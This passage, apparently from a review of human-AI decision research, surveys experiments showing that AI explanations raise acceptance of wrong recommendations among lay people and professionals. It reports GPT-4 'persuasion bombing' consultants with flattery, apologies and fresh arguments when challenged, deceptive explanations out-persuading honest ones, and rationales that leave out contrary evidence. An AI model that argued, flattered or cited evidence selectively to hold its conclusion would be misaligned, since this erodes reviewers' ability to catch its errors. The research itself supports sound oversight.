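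Explanations appear to have made participants more willing to accept answers in general, rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. With sources, the increases were 6.5 and 8.7 points. Averaged over both situations, they were 8.8 and 6.7 points, and a difference of two points could easily be chance in an experiment of this size. A smaller fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) also found that explanations led people to accept more wrong answers.

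Participants rated how well the response justified its answer almost the same whether the explanation defended a right answer (5.52 on a seven-point scale) or a wrong one (5.51). When the response cited no sources, adding an explanation also reduced the share of participants who had a follow-up question from about two-thirds to just over a quarter, even when the answer was wrong. In the disability claim example, a question such as "Is the medication still working?" would lead the caseworker to page two of the doctor's letter.

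Without an explanation, sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by ten points and raised acceptance of right ones by six. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, reversing most of that reduction. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, so part of the benefit may have come from something other than reading the sources. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% of the time if they had links but didn't open any. But participants chose whether to click, so the difference may be partly because more careful people opened links. The linked pages were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which an office can't assume.

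People were also more cautious when an explanation visibly contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues preregistered this comparison but did not assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions arose on their own in three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. The rationale for refusing the disability claim offers even less of a clue than these explanations did, since the model left out the contrary evidence.

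### Tone and content

An explanation doesn't need forceful language to make people follow it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Three quarters of them also saw an explanation, in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

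Marusich and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that more persuasive wording would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. The results supported neither prediction. Only the neutral explanation made people follow the AI significantly more often than seeing the AI's prediction alone. The increase with persuasive wording fell just short of significance, and reliance tapered off with extremely persuasive wording. The four versions did not differ detectably in people's accuracy or in how well their confidence matched it.

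The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty, so the experiment tested their rhetoric rather than their readability. The extremely persuasive ones used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put participants off. Rationales in a benefits office would presumably sound more like the neutral ones.

Marusich and colleagues also reported results from exploratory analyses that they had not preregistered, so these results are tentative. The added reliance came largely from cases where the AI was wrong. People took much longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations. The share of people who were more accurate than the AI was 30.0% among those who saw only predictions, 31.2% among those who saw neutral explanations, and 22.5% and 23.8% among those who saw the two persuasive versions, but this difference was not significant.

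If the added reliance fell mostly on wrong predictions, that would explain why accuracy stayed flat. The AI was correct about 70% of the time. If people had followed it five points more often on both correct and wrong predictions, their accuracy would have risen by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. But an experiment of this size could have missed a two-point rise, so the flat accuracy only weakly supports the exploratory result.

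*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment with 1,192 people and 20 observations per person. Deceptive AI classifications were more persuasive with an explanation than without one, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. The experiment was about belief in misinformation, which is different from signing off a decision about someone else. But a rationale for a wrong refusal, like a deceptive explanation, is an argument for a false conclusion, even if nobody intended to deceive.

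*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) compared genuine explanations with irrelevant ones, using language models in place of human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. An earlier study had found that such explanations scored highly for plausibility and coherence. The same two models then served as the readers and estimated how far off each forecast was.

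The judges were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with a genuine one and 45.8% with an irrelevant one written for a different week. These differences could be due to chance. The judges' average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with a genuine one and 3.90 with an irrelevant one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence, but the increases are small, and the one for irrelevant explanations was not quite statistically significant.

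Their clearest result came from a task closer to review. They altered the consumption figures that the forecasting system used, so that some of its forecasts were unreliable, and asked the judges which forecasts to trust:

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable forecasts accepted | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Unreliable forecasts accepted | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.12 | 1.08 |
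| Criterion c | −1.08 | −1.58 |

The judges caught half as many of the unreliable forecasts when they had explanations. But their ability to tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones (d′) barely changed, so on the signal-detection account they had mainly become more willing to accept any forecast. The explanations accurately described how the system had used the altered figures but did not mention that the figures were implausible for the season. These results concern two models from 2024 and early 2025, so they can't show how people would respond, though they suggest an experiment worth running on people.

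### Declining to answer

The caseworker can also refer the file to a colleague, which is the sensible choice when the evidence is unclear. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on a similar choice, with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to AI advice, and the researchers made sure that it was almost always wrong.

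When no money was at stake, people without AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. With AI, they declined 1% to 6%. The effect was about the same whether people had to request the advice or it appeared automatically.

People with AI therefore answered more questions but got fewer right (9.2%, against 27.5% for people without it). The advice must have led some of them to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without, again when no money was at stake.

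In three of the experiments, the researchers offered some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. Where the advice appeared automatically, this raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14% and the share of questions declined from 1% to 7%. People without AI who faced the same payments declined 39%. So people resist advice more when errors cost them money, as the cost-of-checking account predicts, but with ten cents at stake they still declined far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had also predicted that payments would have less effect on declining when AI was available, but none of the three experiments supported this.

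The study compared having AI advice with having none. No group saw a bare answer, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of written reasons. It does suggest that a recommendation on the screen could make the caseworker less likely to refer an unclear file, even without a rationale. We don't know whether this would happen with a mostly accurate system, and with good advice it would often be reasonable to decline less. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a weak model. They also tried three stronger models, which often answered the questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one.

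### Evidence within reach

Explanations seem to do less harm when people can easily check the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI verdict of true or false, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that opened in the same window with one click. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw a sentence that just repeated the verdict and percentage, a second saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of what raised or lowered the AI's certainty. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

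| What participants saw | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdicts, whether right or wrong. People in all three groups were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. They reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and only three people never opened a document. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a link only about a quarter of the time when one was available. Warren and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from showing the documents in the same window, from explanations that referred directly to passages in them, or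 from the fact-checking task, which may have felt more serious.

Less reassuringly, the last column shows that people with explanations were much less likely to open all the evidence, although they did not make noticeably worse decisions as a result. Some used the explanation as a summary and noticed when it didn't match the document they had opened. Spotting a mismatch would be harder with a long medical file, and Warren and colleagues warn that explanations could still mislead people by citing evidence selectively.

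The choice the experiment offered may also have encouraged scrutiny. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and people often read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then had people choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim. Choosing more research is easier than overriding the AI, because it doesn't commit a person to saying that the AI is wrong.

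A second experiment found a benefit from explanations. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. The verdicts were right for 75% of the listings, according to three car experts. With explanations, people accepted 74.6% of the right verdicts, compared with 69.9% without them. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 40.0%, not a significant change. Their overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points, in line with a preregistered prediction.

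This is a better result than Kim and colleagues found, but it doesn't establish that people catch errors as well with explanations as without them. Only about four of each person's 16 verdicts were wrong, so the estimate for wrong verdicts is rough. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of about eight points in the override rate to a rise of about four. Mishra and colleagues also tested whether explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong verdicts differently, and found no sign of a difference. They conclude that explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them spot its errors.

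The same experiment shows that agreement between a model's verdicts can mislead people. Some participants saw two further verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details. When these two agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct overall verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0%, and of wrong ones from 62.5% to 75.0%. When they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall verdict was correct 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed, so their agreement was no sign that it was correct. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they were not independent opinions. A rationale that lists three grounds for refusing a claim might have a similar effect, because one model selected all three, but the experiment did not test this.

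### Difficulty, evidence and error rates

Significance tests make these experiments look more contradictory than their numbers do. Each row below compares people who saw no explanation with people who saw one:

| Experiment | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, without sources | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, with sources | 73.4% → 79.9% | 68.2% → 76.9% |
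| Warren and colleagues, verdict explained | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |

Both rates rise in every row. The gap between them improves in two rows and worsens in the other two, so the results don't consistently show that explanations help or harm discernment. Warren and colleagues recruited only enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a real increase of four points. The four-point increase they observed could also be due to chance, especially as their explanations of uncertainty slightly lowered both rates.

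The experiments differ much more in how often people accepted wrong advice to begin with, from 35.5% to 78.2%. Task difficulty probably accounts for some of this. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people tend to get wrong, and Palod and colleagues also used hard exam problems. People who can't judge an answer themselves have to rely mostly on how it looks, so results on such tasks probably overstate how often a knowledgeable reviewer would accept an error. They can also understate the effect of an explanation, because if people already accept 78% of wrong answers, an explanation can add at most 22 points.

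Access to evidence probably also matters, but comparing experiments can't show how much, because their tasks and available choices also differed. The best evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment, which randomly assigned links to sources. The links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten points when there was no explanation and by six points when there was one. Experimenters also make evidence unusually easy to use. Warren and colleagues' participants had two relevant documents and knew there were only two. The caseworker has to find the one page that matters in a file where most pages support the refusal or have nothing to do with it.

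As in the example with 1,000 files, the effect of explanations on accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. If the acceptance rates in each experiment stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, explanations would change people's accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Experiment | AI right 50% of the time | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, average with and without sources | +1.1 | +4.9 | +7.2 |
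| Warren and colleagues, verdict explained | −0.4 | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| Mishra and colleagues | +1.2 | +3.0 | +4.0 |

Much of the apparent disagreement over whether explanations improve decisions could therefore come from the error rates that experimenters choose.

Most of these participants had little chance to learn how reliable the AI was. Kim and colleagues did not tell participants that Theta was wrong half the time, and neither they nor Mishra and colleagues told participants whether their decisions were right. Similarly, a caseworker in a benefits office may learn that a refusal was wrong only if the claimant appeals. Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, but participants who read neutral explanations still followed the AI more often than those who saw only its predictions, and were no more accurate.

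## Experiments with professionals

Most participants in those experiments knew little about the questions they had to answer. A caseworker knows the benefit rules and has read many doctors' letters, and organisations that rely on human review assume that someone with this knowledge will spot a bad recommendation. Earlier research found automation bias in experts as well as novices, but mostly with aids that gave short instructions. Experts might do better when the machine gives its reasons, because they know enough to spot flaws in those reasons.

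### Skin diagnosis

The most direct comparison of lay people and professionals is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same main results.

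Participants diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, with and without help from an image classifier. Some saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. Because GPT-4V was explaining another model's prediction, its text was an after-the-fact justification rather than a record of how the classifier worked.

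The lay people had to decide whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each judged 12 images, and the classifier was right about exactly ten of them. Compared with having no AI, their accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
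| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. Each image had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly after a wrong prediction had agreed with it. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations therefore added 4.8 points to the right-acceptance rate and 6.5 points to the wrong-acceptance rate. The increase in wrong acceptance is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants, a statistical model estimates it at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

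Overall accuracy still rose because the classifier was right 83% of the time. If acceptance rates stayed the same, the explanations would do more harm than good with a classifier that was right less than about 58% of the time. Across all four kinds of help, accuracy rose by about 11 points on harmless moles but only about one point on melanomas. The AI therefore mostly prevented false alarms, which are much less serious than missed melanomas.

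Lay people were poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated each one for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, written explanations improved lay people's accuracy more than heat maps or similar images, most clearly when the dermatologists had rated the explanations poorly. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

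The explanations rarely described a feature that was absent. More often, they cited a standard warning sign that was only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the classifier labeled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the explanation was that its two halves did not match. A reader could look at the photograph, see some asymmetry and feel that they had verified the explanation. The reason given for refusing the disability claim has the same weakness, because the claimant may indeed walk to the shops and still qualify.

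### How well the physicians resisted

The physicians had a harder task. They typed in up to three diagnoses for each photograph, choosing from hundreds of skin diseases without knowing the patient's history. On average, the AI was right in 9.5 of their 12 cases. Without its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time.

AI help raised that figure by 21.5 points. Physicians gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the written explanation, the smallest gain of the four. The difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 21-point disadvantage for the explanation to a four-point advantage. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whatever the kind of help.

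Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians from the AI's mistakes. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. If physicians' unaided accuracy was about 11.5% on the cases that the AI got wrong, wrong advice could lower it by at most 11.5 percentage points. The lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. Accuracy also misses some overreliance in a task with many possible answers. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has accepted a wrong recommendation without becoming less accurate. To measure wrong-acceptance, researchers would have to count how often physicians entered the AI's wrong diagnosis.

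A comparison with 320 medical students is more useful because the students did the same task. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. For one of the measures behind this comparison, Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI was right, but this also describes people who ignored the AI and didn't know the answers. Someone with an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would get two in a row wrong 78% of the time, and three in a row wrong 69% of the time. A group that knew less would therefore look more deferential even if it paid no more attention to the AI.

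In the summary by Columbia DBMI, lead author Orson Xu suggests that experts can compare the AI's reasons with what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat the reasons as part of the evidence. This is plausible and would explain the lay people's results. It is less convincing for physicians who could name the disease in only about one photograph in nine, since they had little knowledge of these cases to compare the reasons with. They might have done better with patients in front of them.

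The written explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI. That could help a physician decide which patients to send to a specialist, but physicians in the experiment did not have that choice.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. Half made a diagnosis before seeing it, as in commit-first review. The other half saw it from the start, then reconsidered their diagnosis with the prediction hidden. Final accuracy hardly differed between the two orders for either lay people or physicians.

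The share of deferential participants was higher when the AI came first. For lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. For physicians who saw written explanations, it was 19.0 points, the largest increase for any kind of help. Accounts of the study emphasize this result, which suggests that physicians may lose their resistance if they read a fluent argument before forming a view. But the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of format and order, or about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points is about four physicians.

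Xu and colleagues found some evidence for having clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the model's, but not the clear evidence they claim. Other research on diagnostic software found that early suggestions improved accuracy, while late ones barely helped. An early suggestion can remind a doctor of a disease they would have missed, but it can also stop them from looking for others.

### Radiologists and the format of explanations

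Some explanations may be more useful to professionals than others. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real patients from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a brief answer with little explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

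| | Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | Radiologists' accuracy against no AI | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 15 | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 13 | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

For the list, these figures count only the first diagnosis. There are ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported acceptance separately for advice with correct explanations and advice with incorrect ones.

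Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, and its advantage over the other two formats was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being better able to judge whether the advice was right. The acceptance rates support that explanation only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and a similar share with the brief answer, so the extra reasoning did not help them catch more errors. It doesn't seem to have made errors more persuasive either, and in that respect the radiologists did better than the lay people in the dermatology experiment.

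The gain over the brief answer must have come from the cases where GPT-4 was right. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in one more case, and radiologists accepted its right diagnoses more often. They did so even when the reasoning contained mistakes, accepting 94.0% of right diagnoses with incorrect reasoning and 90.8% of those with correct reasoning. Perhaps they recognised the right diagnosis without needing the explanation, or didn't read it closely.

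Asking GPT-4 for a different kind of explanation also changed some of its diagnoses, so the effect of the format is hard to separate from that of the quality of the advice. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but lost it when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. On those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the brief answer and 77.6% without AI. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format most affected the advice.

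The list did badly because radiologists mostly followed the diagnosis at the top, even when it was wrong. In three of the seven cases where the top diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down. This is surprising because doctors routinely draw up lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. In their published example, the text also explains why each of the other four is less likely, so it works as an argument for the first. A rationale that mentions and dismisses the case for awarding a benefit might have the same effect on a caseworker.

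The rates for wrong diagnoses depend on only four to seven cases per format, and the cases were not always the same, so small differences between formats are meaningless. A gap as wide as the one between 30% and 63% is less likely to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists would have been more accurate if they had accepted every diagnosis it gave.

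### Choices without a right answer

Some decisions have no single right answer. Two experienced caseworkers could decide a borderline claim differently, both within the rules. In an invented experiment, experienced data analysts each work with an AI agent on a problem that has two defensible options, and the experimenters randomly assign which option the agent favours. In this example, the analysts choose that option 86% of the time, and most of them repeat the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent.

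Because the lean is random, a little arithmetic shows how much it matters. If the agent is equally likely to favour either option, people who ignore it will agree with it half the time, whatever their own preferences. Suppose a share *s* of people go whichever way the agent leans and the rest ignore it. Then

agreement = s + (1 − s) ÷ 2

An agreement rate of 86% gives *s* = 72%. Half of that 72% would have chosen the same option anyway, so in this example the lean changes about 36% of the choices.

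This is deference but not overreliance. Neither option is wrong, so there is no wrong-acceptance rate or d′ to calculate. Accepting a sound suggestion can even be sensible, because an analyst who sees little difference between two methods saves time by using the suggested one.

This influence can still matter a great deal to the people affected. The invented agent's lean varies from one analyst to the next, whereas a model in a benefits office might lean the same way on every claim. Suppose the office has 1,000 borderline claims, and caseworkers would award half of them without the model. If the model leans towards refusal and has as much influence as the invented agent, they would award 140 instead of 500. Each refusal would be defensible, but 360 people would lose a benefit because of the model's lean.

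If caseworkers adopt the model's arguments and rarely mention the model, a supervisor might not notice its influence, because the files will look like independent professional judgments that agree. Planting errors in the model's rationales won't reveal this influence in borderline cases, which have no clearly wrong answer. The office could instead give caseworkers borderline test files, have the model write rationales for refusal on a random half and for an award on the rest, and compare the decisions.

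### Questioning the model

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, asked GPT-4 to defend recommendations they doubted. They were using it to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and their colleagues logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

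When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics and information to support it. If they persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further challenges brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". They recommend that employees check facts outside the chat and that companies use separate models to criticise the first model's output.

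The study documents how GPT-4 argued, but Walsh gives no figure for how often consultants accepted a wrong answer, so it isn't clear how much harm the arguments did. The commentator Stephen Downes objects that the researchers tested a model from 2023 and doubts that their business problem had a correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 may sometimes have been defending a reasonable position, and consultants who gave in were not necessarily overrelying on it.

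Even so, the study identifies a weakness in checking a model by questioning it. A challenge is informative only if the model responds differently when it is wrong, so a reviewer learns nothing by challenging a model that defends every answer or always backs down. The caseworker who asks "Are you sure the claimant can manage the condition?" may get a longer argument based on page one of the doctor's letter.

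### A visible error with an AI label

Professionals may also let an error stand even when they have the evidence to spot it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the grade, and the other half that an AI system had.

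A teacher who left the grade alone would be three points from the fair one. These are the average distances after the teachers' corrections:

| Proposed grade | Label: human colleague | Label: AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected harsh grades less when they believed the grades came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased these grades' distance from the fair grade by 0.30 points, or 22%. For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference, so the small improvement under it isn't evidence that it made teachers intervene more often.

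The effect on harsh grades was strongest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. An office that picks staff to review AI recommendations for their confidence with technology might therefore not get the most sceptical reviewers.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh grades from the AI because they considered it competent. This is puzzling because, in their data, teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so the ratings might partly reflect that choice.

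The label had less effect than the proposed grade. Even when the proposed grade carried a colleague's name and the correct answers were marked, teachers corrected on average only about half of the error in grades that were too harsh, and about a third in grades that were too lenient. The experiment included no written explanations, each teacher graded only one exercise, and the grades did not affect real students. Teachers may take more care with their own students, or less care when grading many scripts in one evening.

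### When expertise helps

Professionals can also rely too little on AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists underweighted AI predictions, and that showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information. That is a mistake when both come from the same scan, because the same misleading shadow could cause both to be wrong. Similarly, agreement between a caseworker and a model is weak confirmation if both have relied on page one of the letter. More information about the patient did help the radiologists, presumably because the scan didn't contain it.

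Medical training protects doctors less from overreliance on AI when the task doesn't use that training. DHInsights describes experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI had classified. In one, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors didn't notice. They were no better at spotting the AI's errors than lay people had been in an earlier study.

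Expertise therefore seems to help most when professionals can and do check a recommendation against something other than the model's explanation. A radiologist can look at the scan and recognise a disease. The teachers had a checklist, which should have been enough, but many stayed close to the proposed grade anyway. None of these experiments followed professionals through their ordinary work, unlike the field experiment in *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025), which included 72 experts.

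How much expertise helps the caseworker depends on the kind of error. If the rationale misstates the twelve-month rule, an experienced caseworker will probably notice immediately, because they already know the rule. If the rationale leaves out the doctor's remark about the medication, the caseworker knows from experience only that such remarks tend to turn up late in a letter and are worth looking for. The remark itself is on page two, and even a caseworker with twenty years' experience has to read that page to learn of it.

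## A field experiment in screening applications

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funds ventures that tackle social problems. More than 2,200 applied in 2024. Its staff usually reject about half the applications in a first round. Outside judges then read the rest and choose finalists, who pitch to a panel of experts.

Lane and Boussioux used the first round to test rationales on real applications. They drew 48 at random from the 531 submitted to a health equity contest. Of their 228 screeners, 72 were experts (20 MIT Solve staff and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates). The other 156 were "community screeners", either business undergraduates or people from a leadership programme for students and recent graduates. Together, the screeners made 3,002 pass-or-reject decisions.

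MIT Solve rejects an application that fails any of five criteria. Its staff consider three of them objective: whether the venture has at least a prototype, addresses the contest's theme, and depends on technology. They consider the other two subjective: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to be worth an outside judge's time. The division is debatable, since completeness sounds more factual than relevance to a theme.

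GPT-4 scored each application on each criterion and wrote about 200 words of reasons. The researchers prompted it to pass only applications that clearly met the criterion, and they treated any score below 75% as a rejection. On this basis, it recommended passing 20 of the 48 applications.

Each screener worked in two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with its rationale. Everyone could open the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes. Five 200-word rationales take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so screeners could not read them all in time, let alone the application as well.

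### Agreement with GPT-4

The first column of figures below is a baseline. It shows how often people who never saw GPT-4's recommendation made the same decision anyway.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 applications) | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on an objective criterion (11) | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion (17) | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

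The bare recommendation increased agreement in every row, but adding the rationale increased it further only for subjective rejections. This further increase is the 12-point effect in the 2024 paper, and it hardly changed when Lane and Boussioux adjusted for differences between screeners and between applications. However, it comes from only 17 applications, and a different 17 might have given a noticeably different figure.

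When GPT-4 recommended passing an application and included a written rationale, this made non-experts about 16 percentage points more likely to pass it than they were without AI, and experts only about three points more likely. Both groups responded to GPT-4's recommended rejections in much the same way.

The refusal of the disability claim rests partly on whether the limitation has lasted twelve months, which is mostly a question of fact, and partly on whether the claimant can "manage" the condition, which calls for judgement. If the MIT Solve result also holds for disability claims, the rationale is more likely to sway the caseworker on whether the claimant can manage.

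### Three versions of the result

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported on the same number of decisions and described an "oversight paradox", in which explanations that should help people oversee the AI made them rely on it more. They found that people with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendations than people without it, especially when it recommended rejection. But in the 2024 tables, overall agreement was 54% with no AI, 73% with the bare recommendation and 75% with the rationale, so the recommendation itself accounts for nearly all of the increase.

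Lane and colleagues also found that people agreed more when the rationale was persuasive and when GPT-4's assessments were consistent across criteria. The same model wrote all five assessments, so their consistency was no more reassuring than the matching verdicts in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment.

More agreement is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. To find out, Lane and Boussioux had MIT Solve judges each rate six of the 48 applications, and averaged the ratings. Screeners with good discernment should pass applications that the judges rate highly and reject those they rate poorly. These are the gaps between the average ratings of passed and rejected applications, calculated from the 2024 results:

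| What the judges rated | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the contest | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of AI help widened the gap. Lane and Boussioux conclude that screeners chose better applications with the bare recommendation than with the rationale, but the differences between those two columns could easily be due to chance, and the order reverses for feasibility. The 2025 version concluded more cautiously that both kinds of help beat screening without AI and that rationales did not improve quality further.

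The 2026 version reports worse results for rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that bare recommendations improve decisions and narrative explanations do not, "despite inducing higher compliance". This version's benchmark was an expert panel's view of which applications should advance. People who saw rationales followed more of GPT-4's wrong rejections, "substantially increasing false negatives" (applications that screeners rejected but the panel would have advanced). Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's account of the study, adds that the panel had four members and that false positives fell. Neither account gives the size of these changes, so it is hard to know how much harm the rationales did. Both describe all 228 evaluators as experienced, although more than two thirds were the community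 screeners.

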